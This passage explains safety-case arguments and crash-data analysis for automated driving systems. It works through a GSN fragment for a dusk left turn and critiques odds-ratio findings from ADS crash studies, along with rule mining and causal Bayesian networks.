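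This structure helps readers with different interests find the parts they need, but a problem that involves several branches can be missed by all of them. Suppose remote staff take too long to help a vehicle stuck on a railway crossing. The process argument might cover their training and the product argument the vehicle's request for help, but the safety case might still contain no claim that help arrives in time. Loba and colleagues also leave open how to connect criteria for overall crash rates with criteria for single scenarios.

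### Arguments about learned perception

An ADS often recognises other road users with a machine-learned model, which engineers train on examples instead of programming with explicit rules. Nobody can specify the correct output for every possible image. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, therefore states the safety requirement as a contract: if the input meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees. For example, if the lens is clean and an oncoming vehicle is within a set distance, the model must detect it in at least one of five consecutive images. The system is acceptably safe if:

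P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*

Here *A* means the input meets the assumptions, *G* means the output meets the guarantees, and *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD.

Burton describes how a failure develops in stages. A cause, such as a shortage of training images taken at dusk, produces an insufficiency in the model, which recognises vehicles poorly in low light. This has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, such as a dark car with one headlight. The model then makes an error by missing the car. The error becomes a safety-related failure if later processing does not correct it enough to prevent an unsafe action.

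The contract enters the GSN diagram as a goal, which the developer can support with four kinds of evidence. The first is direct measurement of the failure rate. The second is analysis of the model's insufficiencies, including which conditions trigger errors, whether errors cluster, and how small changes to the image affect the model's output. The third is the proportion of dangerous errors caught by measures that work while the car is driving, such as a comparison with radar. The fourth concerns changes to the design, such as a more balanced training set. After making these changes, the developer has to repeat the measurements to find out whether they helped.

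A test-set score belongs to the first category and does not support a safety claim by itself, partly because a test set usually counts every sample equally, whatever its frequency on the road. Suppose a developer tests a model on images of 10,000 oncoming vehicles, 9,800 by day and 200 at dusk. The model misses 49 by day, or 0.5 per cent, and 20 at dusk, or 10 per cent, so its overall score is 99.3 per cent. If a fifth of the vehicles that the fleet encounters come at dusk, the model will miss 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 per cent of them, more than three times the 0.7 per cent it missed in the test.

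The score also doesn't show whether errors are isolated or consecutive. If the model missed 10 per cent of vehicles at dusk and its errors were independent from one image to the next, it would miss a vehicle in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 sequences. But if it misses a car because one headlight is out, it will probably miss the same car every time, and the rate of five consecutive misses could be close to one in ten. Later processing can filter out occasional errors much more easily than persistent ones. False alarms and missed vehicles also have different consequences, since a false alarm may only make the automated car wait.

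Burton provides a way to organise evidence but does not demonstrate that any particular model is safe. Even with evidence from all four categories, the developer has to infer the failure rate on the road from a limited set of measurements. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and says the evidence should make it as small as possible.

### A left turn at dusk

The following fragment applies these ideas to a left turn across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. The turn is difficult because the car has to judge the approach of other vehicles in fading light. All the figures are invented.

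The car needs half a second to decide and four seconds to clear the oncoming lane, and the developer adds a margin of 1.5 seconds, for a total of six seconds. A vehicle at 45 mph covers 121 metres in that time, so the car has to detect every oncoming vehicle within that distance.

- G1 (goal): The vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic at dusk with acceptable risk.
    - C1 (context): The turn takes place at traffic lights with no left-turn arrow, on dry 35 mph streets in the ODD.
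    - C2 (context): Dusk is the half hour after sunset.
    - C3 (context): Acceptable risk means at most 1 injury crash per 10 million turns.
    - A1 (assumption): Oncoming vehicles travel at no more than 45 mph.
    - S1 (strategy): Divide injury crashes by how they happen and give each group a share of the limit.
        - G2 (goal): Crashes in which the car overlooks an oncoming vehicle cause at most 0.4 injury crashes per 10 million turns.
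            - A2 (assumption): The car has to wait for an oncoming vehicle in at most 40 per cent of turns.
            - S2 (strategy): Follow the chain of events from an overlooked vehicle to an injury.
                - G2.1 (goal): In turns where the car has to wait, its cameras overlook the oncoming vehicle at most once in 10,000 turns.
                    - Sn1 (solution): Results from 30,000 recorded encounters at dusk, with no vehicle overlooked.
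                - G2.2 (goal): The radar detects at least 99 per cent of the vehicles that the cameras overlook.
                    - Sn2 (solution): Radar results for 300 vehicles that earlier camera software overlooked, with all 300 detected.
                - G2.3 (goal): When both cameras and radar overlook a vehicle, at most one case in ten ends in an injury crash.
                    - Sn3 (solution): Simulations of the turn with a model of how other drivers brake.
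        - G3 (goal): Crashes in which the car notices an oncoming vehicle but misjudges the gap cause at most 0.2 injury crashes per 10 million turns.
            - J1 (justification): The six-second gap covers the decision, the turn and a margin of 1.5 seconds.
            - Sn4 (solution): Results from 150 million simulated turns, with no injury crash.
        - G4 (goal): Crashes in which the car judges the gap correctly but does not clear the lane in time cause at most 0.2 injury crashes per 10 million turns.
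            - Sn5 (solution): Fault analysis of the motor, brakes and steering, and results from 200 turns on a test track.
        - G5 (undeveloped goal): Crashes with anyone other than an oncoming vehicle cause at most 0.2 injury crashes per 10 million turns.

The step from G2, G3, G4 and G5 to G1 is deductive. Every injury crash during the turn belongs to one of the four groups, and their limits add up to 1 per 10 million. The step to G2 is also deductive, because the chain of events gives:

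0.4 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.4 per 10 million

The arithmetic is correct only if G2.2 means that the radar detects 99 per cent of the vehicles *that the cameras miss*, which is harder than detecting 99 per cent of all vehicles. If both detect motorcycles poorly, the radar might detect only 80 per cent of the vehicles the cameras miss. The rate under G2 would then rise to 8 injury crashes per 10 million turns, eight times the limit for the whole manoeuvre.

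The steps from the solutions to the goals are inductive. If there are no misses in 30,000 encounters, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below one in 10,000, but only if the encounters are independent and typical of dusk in the ODD. The radar evidence is weaker because it comes from vehicles that earlier camera software missed, and the current software may miss different ones.

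Assumption A1 also needs attention, because a driver doing 60 mph covers 121 metres in 4.5 seconds and arrives just as the car clears the lane. The developer could measure speeds at the relevant junctions and replace the assumption with a goal supported by that evidence.

G5 is undeveloped, so the argument does not yet support G1, however good the other branches are. The gap also affects G4. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the crossing in the side street while the car is turning. The car brakes and stops in the oncoming lane, where another vehicle may hit it. G4 covers that crash, but nobody was on the crossing in the track tests. A reviewer trying to refute the argument would look for cases like this, where one part of the system creates a problem for another by behaving correctly.

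### Arguing that no hazard is missing

The group "anyone other than an oncoming vehicle" in G5 makes the list of crashes logically complete, but the developer still has to work out which people or objects to test for. The same problem affects the whole safety case, because a developer can show that it has dealt with every hazard on its list even if the list is incomplete.

In a typical example from SCSC's introduction to GSN, the strategy is to argue that the developer has eliminated all hazards, and the attached assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified". Assumptions need no support in GSN, so a diagram can follow all the rules without giving any evidence for its most doubtful statement.

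A developer can do better by making completeness a goal and supporting it with several different searches. Engineers can work backwards from possible harms and forwards from component failures, study crash records, and look for surprises in road tests. If a new search finds nothing that earlier ones missed, confidence in the list grows. The step remains inductive because the evidence is only that people looked and found nothing more. Loba and colleagues, following ISO 21448, ask for separate arguments about known and unknown scenarios. The developer needs enough confidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios will not violate any acceptance criterion.

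The overlap between two hazard searches can give a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. But engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The calculation also doesn't show how serious the missing hazards are.

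*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) lists losses instead of hazards to avoid the problem. A loss event is an accident or near-accident, such as a collision with a pedestrian. The possible categories of loss do not depend on how the system is designed, so the list can be made complete by adding a category for all "other" losses. A quantitative risk norm then sets a maximum frequency for each category. The two sub-goals under the top goal are that the norm covers every loss event that applies in the ODD and that the ADS statistically meets the norm in operation.

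To meet the norm, the ADS maintains a model of its surroundings and its own condition, including how reliable its sensors are and how well it can brake. It combines this model with statistics on how often dangerous events occur, such as an animal running into the road. These statistics constrain its driving even when nothing unusual is in view. In the left turn, for example, the car might wait for a longer gap at dusk to allow for its sensors' poorer performance in low light. Further goals require the car to stay within its ODD and the developer to keep the underlying models valid there.

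The published argument has 20 goals and no solutions. Gyllenhammar and colleagues leave several challenges open. Nobody has yet shown how to reliably estimate what the sensors, perception system and vehicle can do at a given moment, particularly when perception relies on machine learning. The car also needs a simplified version of the risk model to use while driving. The method must also cover all loss events and the full complexity of an ADS, which earlier work has not demonstrated.

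The "other" category solves only part of the completeness problem. To calculate the probability of each loss, the developer still has to know which events could cause it. Here Gyllenhammar and colleagues assume that "all statistically relevant adverse events are properly considered", so they assume completeness for causes, although they set out to establish it for losses. To reduce the risk of missing rare events, they propose using crash statistics and other data that do not depend on the particular ADS, but they accept that some rare events have yet to happen. Such data are useful for hazards that all drivers face, such as animals and speeding motorists, but much less useful for failures specific to automated driving, because most recorded crashes involve human drivers.

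## Deciding which hazards need the most argument

A developer with a long list of hazards cannot examine all of them in equal depth. A hazard deserves more attention if it could hurt someone badly, if the vehicle will meet it often, or if the engineers are unsure how the vehicle will cope. For such a hazard, the developer splits the safety claim into sub-claims and supports each with evidence from sources that are unlikely to share the same error. ISO 26262 already uses integrity levels to scale safety measures for malfunctions in this way, but developers have to make a similar judgement about driving behaviour.

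The invented figures below show why doubt matters as well as expected harm. Brackets give the range the engineers consider plausible.

| Hazard | Encounters per million miles | Probability of a crash | Crashes with a serious injury | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car ahead brakes hard | 1,000 | 0.001 (0.0008–0.0012) | 1% | 0.010 (0.008–0.012) |
| A cyclist emerges from behind a van at dusk | 2 | 0.015 (0.003–0.3) | 30% | 0.009 (0.002–0.18) |
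| The car scrapes a kerb while parking | 500 | 0.01 (0.009–0.011) | 0.01% | 0.0005 (0.00045–0.00055) |

The braking car is slightly more dangerous than the cyclist according to the best estimates. But the engineers have tested hard braking thousands of times and the cyclist scenario only a few dozen times, so the cyclist estimate is less certain. The upper end of its range is 15 times as many serious injuries as the upper end for braking. The cyclist hazard therefore needs the more detailed argument, with separate claims about detecting a half-hidden rider, predicting where the rider will go and slowing down beside parked vans.

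Crash records can help with this ranking because they may reveal weaknesses that no engineer thought of. They are also easy to misread because they contain only the drives that ended in a crash.

### A comparison of 548 crashes

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with crashes of human-driven vehicles. The data on ADS crashes came from reports that companies filed with the state and with NHTSA, while the data on human-driven crashes came from California's database of police reports.

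For each ADS crash, Abdel-Aty and Ding picked five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place, on the same type of road, and on the same day of the week and time of day. If a junction or city street had too few of these crashes, they took others from within five miles. They tried different numbers of crashes per ADS crash and chose five because the results had stopped changing much by then.

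They then used conditional logistic regression, which works within each group of six crashes. Given that exactly one of the six involved an ADS, the model estimates which one it was from features such as lighting and weather:

P(crash *i* is the ADS crash) = exp(*β* · *x*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*β* · *x*ⱼ)

Here *x* lists the features of a crash, *β* holds a weight for each feature, and the sum runs over all six crashes. The software finds the weights that best pick out the actual ADS crashes across the 548 groups. The exponential of a weight is an odds ratio, so the weight of 1.658 for dawn or dusk gives an odds ratio of 5.25. If only one of six otherwise similar crashes happened at dawn or dusk, the model gives it a 5.25 ÷ (5.25 + 5) = 51 per cent chance of being the ADS crash. Without any association, the chance would be one in six.

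The table gives all eleven features that Abdel-Aty and Ding found significant. The unmatched ratios come from the shares in their supplement, which cover the 548 ADS crashes and all of the roughly 35,000 human crashes, including those the matching left out.

| Feature | Share of ADS crashes | Share of human crashes | Unmatched odds ratio | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
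| Dawn or dusk | 2.6% | 4.9% | 0.51 | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Turning | 10.8% | 10.5% | 1.03 | 1.99 (1.42–2.78) |
| Rain | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.55 | 0.34 (0.20–0.58) |
| Going straight | 45.8% | 58.1% | 0.61 | 0.30 (0.18–0.50) |
| Entering a traffic lane | 9.0% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 0.27 (0.21–0.34) |
| Backing | 1.9% | 2.8% | 0.67 | 0.49 (0.37–0.66) |
| Running off the road | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.07 | 0.02 (0.01–0.05) |
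| Rear-end crash | 48.2% | 45.3% | 1.12 | 0.46 (0.32–0.66) |
| Broadside crash | 6.9% | 7.4% | 0.93 | 0.17 (0.09–0.33) |
| Moderate injury | 8.0% | 5.7% | 1.46 | 0.63 (0.41–0.99) |
| Fatal injury | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.20 | 0.10 (0.06–0.16) |

The dusk result depends on about 14 ADS crashes. Before matching, dusk was half as common among ADS crashes as among human ones, and afterwards it was five times as common. This reversal is possible if the two groups drove in different places or at different hours, but a reviewer would want to examine those crashes before relying on the result.

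The figures in the fatal row are plainly inconsistent. A share of 0.2 per cent means a single fatal ADS crash, and an interval based on one crash would normally span a factor of about 50. The published interval spans only a factor of three, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The dusk interval is wide enough for a count of 14 crashes.

### What the odds ratio measures

Abdel-Aty and Ding compared the characteristics of ADS crashes with those of human crashes, not with those of safe journeys, so even the controls in their study are crashes. The ratio of 5.25 therefore describes how the make-up of ADS crashes differs from that of human crashes. It does not mean that an ADS is five times as likely as a person to crash at dusk.

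The number of crashes in any condition is the number of miles multiplied by the crash rate. An odds ratio for dusk therefore has two parts:

odds ratio = (ADS odds of driving at dusk ÷ human odds of driving at dusk) × (ADS dusk-to-day ratio of crash rates ÷ human dusk-to-day ratio)

Either part can produce a high ratio even if the ADS drives no worse than a human at dusk, as two hypothetical fleets show.

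| | Million miles by day | Million miles at dusk | Crashes by day | Crashes at dusk | Dusk odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 1 | 40 | 5 | 0.125 | |
| Fleet A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 2.4 |
| Fleet B | 10 | 3 | 40 | 15 | 0.375 | 3.0 |

Human drivers crash 4 times per million miles by day and 5 times at dusk. Fleet A crashes once per million miles by day and 3 times at dusk, so it is safer than human drivers in both conditions. Its odds ratio is 2.4 because its advantage is smaller at dusk. Fleet B crashes at the same rates as human drivers in both conditions. Its odds ratio is 3 only because its odds of driving at dusk are three times those of human drivers.

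Fleet A performs worse as the light fades, and its engineers should find out why. Fleet B has no particular weakness at dusk, but dusk still matters to its safety case because it drives then so often.

Abdel-Aty and Ding encourage the wrong reading in their abstract, where they say that ADS crashes happen more often than human ones at dusk and when turning. *Applying MambaAttention, TabPFN, and TabTransformers to Classify SAE Automation Levels in Crashes* (2025) repeats it, giving 5.25 as the increase in the odds of an ADS vehicle being in a crash. In *Self-driving cars are safer just not at dawn or dusk*, the news agency AAP even listed rain among the weaknesses, although the ratio for rain was 0.34. That low ratio doesn't prove that an ADS is safer in the rain either, because test fleets may have driven less in bad weather.

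### What matching leaves in

Matching removes some of the differences in exposure. If robotaxis often drive through busy downtown junctions in the evening, the analyst compares their crashes with human drivers' crashes at those junctions at the same hour. This could greatly reduce Fleet B's ratio.

But matching by time of day makes the dusk result hard to interpret. A group of six crashes adds nothing to the dusk estimate if all six happened in the same light. At a given place and hour, the light varies mainly with the season. In San Francisco at 6 pm, it is bright in June, nearly dusk in early March and dark in December. Close matching on time would therefore base the dusk ratio largely on comparisons between seasons. Test driving in California rose from 1.6 million miles in 2020 to 6.0 million in 2022, so a fleet could easily have driven more in some seasons than others.

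Matching also can't correct for differences in how crashes get into the two databases. California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report even minor property damage. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report it even then. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, around half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Some drivers avoid reporting crashes so that their insurance premiums don't rise.

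According to the study's supplement, test vehicles had 67 crashes in 2.6 million miles in 2019, or 25 per million miles. California's human drivers had 187,211 in 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million. The test vehicles' rate is almost 50 times as high, but the human figure counts only crashes that injured or killed someone. Abdel-Aty and Ding rule out a direct comparison for a different reason, that the two groups differ so much in size and exposure.

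A reporting gap cancels out of an odds ratio if it is the same in every condition. If human drivers report half their crashes both by day and at dusk, the ratio for dusk doesn't change. But they might report half their crashes when going straight and only a quarter when turning, because cars turn slowly and do little damage. If ADS companies report every crash, the odds ratio for turning would then be 2, almost exactly the 1.99 that Abdel-Aty and Ding found, even if the two groups had identical crashes.

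Another difficulty is that a person may have been driving in some of the 548 crashes. In the wider ADS dataset, 67 vehicles ran into the back of another car, and a person was driving in 72 per cent of those cases. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not describe removing manually driven vehicles from the 548 crashes, and any that remain would provide little evidence about the software.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light and that shadows and reflections may confuse them. For turning, they suggest that the vehicles may have poor awareness of complex situations or be so cautious that they cause rear-end crashes. These explanations are reasonable, but the study didn't test them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid said that the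 statistical approach hides specific problems and that finding them would take more detailed accident studies.

### What newer fleets show

The crashes in the study date mainly from 2016 to 2022, when most of the vehicles were test cars with a safety driver. The fleet has since changed. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) gives NHTSA figures for light vehicles, in which vehicles with no safety driver accounted for 14 per cent of reported crashes in 2022 and 89 per cent in the first half of 2025.

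Crashes at dawn and dusk are still scarce. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) counts 43 among 1,477 ADS crashes, or 2.9 per cent. Twilight lasts about an hour a day, or 4 per cent of the day, so a fleet that drove evenly around the clock would have slightly fewer twilight crashes than its mileage predicts. The newer count therefore doesn't suggest a fivefold excess, but it doesn't rule out a problem either, because robotaxis do not drive evenly around the clock and the people who fill in the reports may use "dusk" loosely.

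Darkness is a better example of how shares can mislead. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, but 41 per cent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human crashes in the same areas. The odds ratio is about 1.8, which does not by itself show that Waymo is worse than human drivers at night.

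By a rough calculation from published counts, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark per million miles driven at all hours (26 crashes in about 50 million miles), compared with 1.09 for human drivers. Its crash rate in the dark would match the human rate only if it did less than half as much of its driving in the dark as people do. That seems unlikely for a service that takes people home at night. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by lighting, and they warn against reading shares of crashes as likelihoods of crashing. They also count dawn and dusk as light, so their figures do not show how the cars perform at dusk.

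*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses newer data, comparing driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as in a left turn through oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for ADS as for human drivers. The range covers several ways of deciding which ADS crashes would have been reported to police.

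This is compatible with the earlier ratio of 1.99 because the two studies counted different crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding included all types of crash during turns in either direction, while Jang looked at a narrower type of crash in driverless vehicles. Jang's result also depends on how a language model classified each crash from the companies' accounts. The model was right 74 per cent of the time where Jang could check its labels against other fields in the reports, but those fields cannot identify turn-across-path crashes. The result is also still about shares of crashes, and a fleet whose route planner avoids difficult left turns would have few such crashes however badly it made those turns.

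Jang also gives an example of a false pattern. Under one definition of a serious crash, the share of serious crashes that involved backing was ten times as large for ADS vehicles as for human-driven ones. That definition included any crash followed by a tow, and robotaxi companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after minor damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the ADS sample.

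### Searching crash reports for patterns

Some researchers use an algorithm to find patterns instead of testing features they have chosen. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) first sorted 2,380 federal crash reports on driver-assistance systems and ADS vehicles into four clusters of similar crashes. Only one cluster consisted mainly of crashes involving ADS vehicles.

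Within each cluster, they searched for rules of the form "if a crash has feature A, it tends to have feature B". They ranked the rules by lift:

lift = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means the two features occur together as often as they would by chance. The search produced 9,165 rules, and Palit and colleagues interpreted the ten with the highest lift in each cluster.

The strongest rule for ADS vehicles, with a lift of 13.26, was that if the robotaxi company Zoox reported a crash on a dry road, the vehicle was a Toyota. It always held because Zoox's test vehicles in these reports were Toyotas. The lift is high only because Toyotas were rare in the cluster, at about 7.5 per cent. Ranking by lift favours rules like this, which describe who owns which cars.

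Palit and colleagues' more interesting interpretations go beyond their data. They conclude from the 47 per cent of crashes at intersections that Level 4 vehicles struggle with complex traffic. But city driving involves many intersections, human drivers crash there too, and the study has no mileage or human crash data for comparison. The clustering is also technically weak because it converts categories such as makes of car into numbers and measures the distance between them, so two makes can count as similar just because they happened to receive nearby numbers.

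Reading crash reports can help identify hazards that a safety case needs to address. Espeland's colleagues at NHTSA read the account of each crash, including sideswipes in which another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle. About a quarter of the sideswipes without a safety driver happened while the ADS vehicle was picking up a passenger, compared with none of those with a safety driver. The difference is probably because test cars pick up few passengers. But two of the accounts describe a passenger opening a door into the path of a passing car. This is a hazard of running a taxi service, and a safety case needs an argument about it even though the difference between the two groups has nothing to do with how well the software drives.

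### Association, intervention and counterfactual

To decide what to fix, engineers need to know what causes a crash. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question. An association question is about what tends to occur together, such as whether ADS crashes happen at dusk more often than human ones. An intervention question is about what would happen if someone changed only one thing, such as the light. A counterfactual question is about how a particular event would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a car that hit a cyclist at dusk would have hit the same cyclist at noon.

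*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) shows how the first two can give opposite answers. In its invented example, a camera misses 5.5 per cent of objects, and weather affects both how bright an object looks and how easy it is to detect. The figures below follow from the paper's published probabilities.

| Brightness | Miss rate when objects happen to be this bright | Miss rate if engineers make every object this bright |
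|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High brightness looks best in the observed data and is the worst choice in practice. Objects are usually bright when the sun is out, and the camera works well in sunshine for other reasons. To find the effect of brightness alone, engineers have to keep the weather as it was: 60 per cent sun, 30 per cent rain and 10 per cent snow. In high brightness, the camera misses 4, 8 and 10.5 per cent of objects in these three conditions. The calculation is then:

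P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 5.85%

The "do" means that someone sets the brightness rather than observing it. Gansch and colleagues compare two designs for software that adjusts the image before detection. Favouring high brightness, as the correlation suggests, raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent, while shifting images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

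Their tool, a causal Bayesian network, is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each cause and effect. It resembles a fault tree, but a standard fault tree treats its basic causes as independent, while the network can include links between them. For example, it can show that heavy traffic makes it more likely that one vehicle hides another.

The network can also help rank hazards. Gansch and colleagues calculate how many times lower the failure rate would be if a difficult condition never occurred. In a second invented example, with two sensors, missed objects would fall by a factor of 4.6 without heavy or average traffic, 2.3 without long distances and 2.0 without occlusion, where something blocks the view. An analyst who used plain correlations would have calculated 2.5 for occlusion and ranked it above distance, because occlusion often occurs in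 heavy traffic, which also causes misses in other ways.

The network also shows which conditions are worst together. Heavy occlusion in dense traffic makes a miss 32 times as likely as in the easiest conditions, because it weakens both sensors at once. Separate arguments about traffic and occlusion might not cover this combined effect.

These results depend on the accuracy of the diagram. Experts draw the arrows, and if they leave out a common cause, the calculation can be wrong in the same way as a simple correlation. Gansch and colleagues have not yet tried the method on data from a real vehicle. But it has an advantage over mining rules from crash reports, because analysts must state which causes they believe in, and a reviewer can disagree with a particular arrow.

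### Following up the dusk finding

A developer should treat the ratio of 5.25 as a reason to investigate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* also treats incident reports this way, as a form of surveillance.

The first task is to check the pattern against exposure. The developer knows where its vehicles were at every moment and can calculate the sun's height, so it can count its miles at dusk exactly. Human mileage is harder to get. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter* combined county crash and mileage data with detailed traffic volumes and found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 am. A similar study of dusk would have to sort traffic by sunlight as well as by time of day.

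The choice of human benchmark can change how large a hazard appears. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, found that other drivers hit automated test vehicles from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. Compared with the human rate in business and industrial areas, 7.6, the gap was just over twofold instead of almost fivefold. The test vehicles were more often standing still than moving when they were hit, so Goodall concluded that where and when they stopped was a more plausible cause of the remaining gap than sudden braking.

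If no mileage data is available, analysts can sometimes estimate mileage from how often other drivers hit the car, since this rises with the distance it drives. Jang applied this method to serious rear-end crashes and found that ADS vehicles hit the car ahead 0.12 times for each time another car hit them from behind, compared with 1 for human drivers. The method fails if the ADS makes other drivers more likely to hit it, for instance by braking abruptly, because the analyst would then overestimate how much it drove.

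Suppose the developer confirms that its crash rate rises more at dusk than the human rate does. It now needs a mechanism that it can test. Three candidates predict different things:

- If low sun dazzles the cameras, the problem should be worst when the car drives towards the sun.
- If the cameras adjust too slowly to changing light, it should also appear at the exits of tunnels.
- If the real cause is evening traffic, it should persist at 6 pm in June, when the sun is still high.

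The developer can look for these differences in its driving logs before running any new tests. It should also read the reports of its dusk crashes. In the sample of 1,477, the ADS vehicle was most often stopped or parked before the crash, and poor camera vision does not easily explain why someone else drove into a stationary car.

Next, engineers vary only the light. In simulation, they can replay the same pedestrian crossing with the sun at different heights and directions, keeping the speeds, positions and road surface fixed. They can also reconstruct a real dusk crash and rerun it in daylight to test whether it would have happened anyway. If the simulated car still crashes at noon, dusk probably did not make the difference. These tests depend on the simulator reproducing glare accurately, so the engineers should repeat some of the runs on a test track. They cannot hold everything constant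 there, but they can use the same dummy pedestrian and speed on several evenings.

Suppose the tests show that the car detects pedestrians at 45 metres in daylight but sometimes only at 24 metres when it faces a low sun. Earlier, the car needed 26 metres to stop from 25 mph on a wet road. The developer now has a specific problem, and can replace one broad claim about driving at dusk with several narrower ones:

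- The car recognises when low sun has shortened its detection range.
- It then slows down enough to stop within the shorter range.
- The radar detects pedestrians whom the dazzled cameras miss.
- The car avoids streets where slowing down would create an unacceptable risk from behind.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The left-turn argument in the previous section would need the same treatment for oncoming cars. If changing the light makes no difference in any test, the developer can keep the original claim and add the results as evidence, but should then look for another cause of the higher crash rate.

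### Hazards that leave no pattern

Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement lists about 40 features. Even if none of them differed between ADS and human crashes, an analyst using the usual 5 per cent threshold would expect about two false findings. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001. The dusk and turning results meet this stricter threshold, so chance alone is not a good explanation for them, though bias could be. The moderate-injury result, with a p-value of 0.046, does not meet it.

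Old findings become less useful as the software changes. A developer may have fixed the cause of a pattern from 2020, or introduced a weakness last month that does not yet appear in crash data. Developers can still use an old association to choose a test to run on the current software.

Failing to find an association is weak evidence of safety, especially when crashes are few. Suppose a fleet would normally be expected to have five crashes at dusk, and a fault doubles that number to ten. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent, an analyst would report a problem only after seeing at least ten crashes. Even with the fault, there is a 46 per cent chance of seeing nine or fewer. Differences in exposure can also hide a weakness. If Fleet A in the earlier example cut its dusk driving by a factor of 2.4, its odds ratio would be 1, even though its crash rate would still triple at dusk.

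The most severe hazards may leave no pattern in crash data. A fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles has a 61 per cent chance of causing no deaths in 50 million miles, about the distance that Waymo's driverless cars covered in the data Teoh and colleagues used. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the dragging crash described earlier involved a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. An odds ratio would not have put dragging a pedestrian near the top of Cruise's list of hazards. To rank it there, Cruise's engineers would have had to ask what the car might do after a collision and how badly that could end.

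## Gathering evidence before driverless operation

Developers need evidence of safety before their first driverless trip. Waymo (2020) describes starting with hazard analysis, then testing the software in chosen scenarios, and finally estimating how a whole fleet would perform. Waymo considers no single method sufficient, and UN rules also call for several kinds of test.

| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports | How it can mislead |
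|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The design and the ODD | Causes of harm and safety requirements | Engineers have found the hazards and planned for them | Nobody thought of a hazard |
| Requirement verification | Requirements and finished parts | A pass or fail for each requirement | The developer built what it specified | The requirement was wrong |
| Scenario tests in simulation | Recorded or invented conflicts | Simulated crashes and injuries | The ADS handles these conflicts well enough | The scenarios or the simulator are unrealistic |
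| Closed-course tests | The real vehicle and staged conflicts | Measured detection, braking and steering | The vehicle performs as engineers predicted | There are few tests, in tidy conditions |
| Supervised road driving | Real traffic and a test driver | Crashes, takeovers and new scenarios | The ADS copes with traffic in its ODD | The test driver prevents the worst outcomes |
| Formal proof | Mathematical models and assumptions | Proof that a rule always holds | The design has no gap within the model | Real traffic breaks an assumption |

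### Hazard analysis and requirements

Waymo uses three established methods of hazard analysis. Fault tree analysis works back from a harmful event to its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis works forward from one failed part to the consequences. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies when commands given by people or parts of the system would be dangerous. It can find hazards in which nothing has failed, as in the earlier left turn, where the car brakes for a pedestrian and stops in the oncoming lane.

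A fault tree can greatly underestimate the chance of failure if it leaves out a shared cause. Suppose a car has two braking systems, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 100 million. But if both draw power from a supply with a one in a million chance of failing in any hour, the car is about 100 times as likely to lose its brakes.

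Favarò and colleagues estimate the probability and worst plausible severity of each cause before any safety measures, then set requirements for causes that exceed a risk target. They also track the percentage of planned analyses that engineers have finished. A score of 100 per cent means the engineers completed their plan, but the plan could have left something out.

Verification checks the finished system against the requirements. A car that uses motorways needs sensors with a longer range than one that stays on 25 mph streets, so engineers set a minimum range and measure whether the sensors achieve it. Waymo attaches a measurable test to every requirement and assesses the risk of any requirement that the system has not met. These tests cannot show that the minimum range was long enough, so the developer also has to test the whole system in situations where it might crash.

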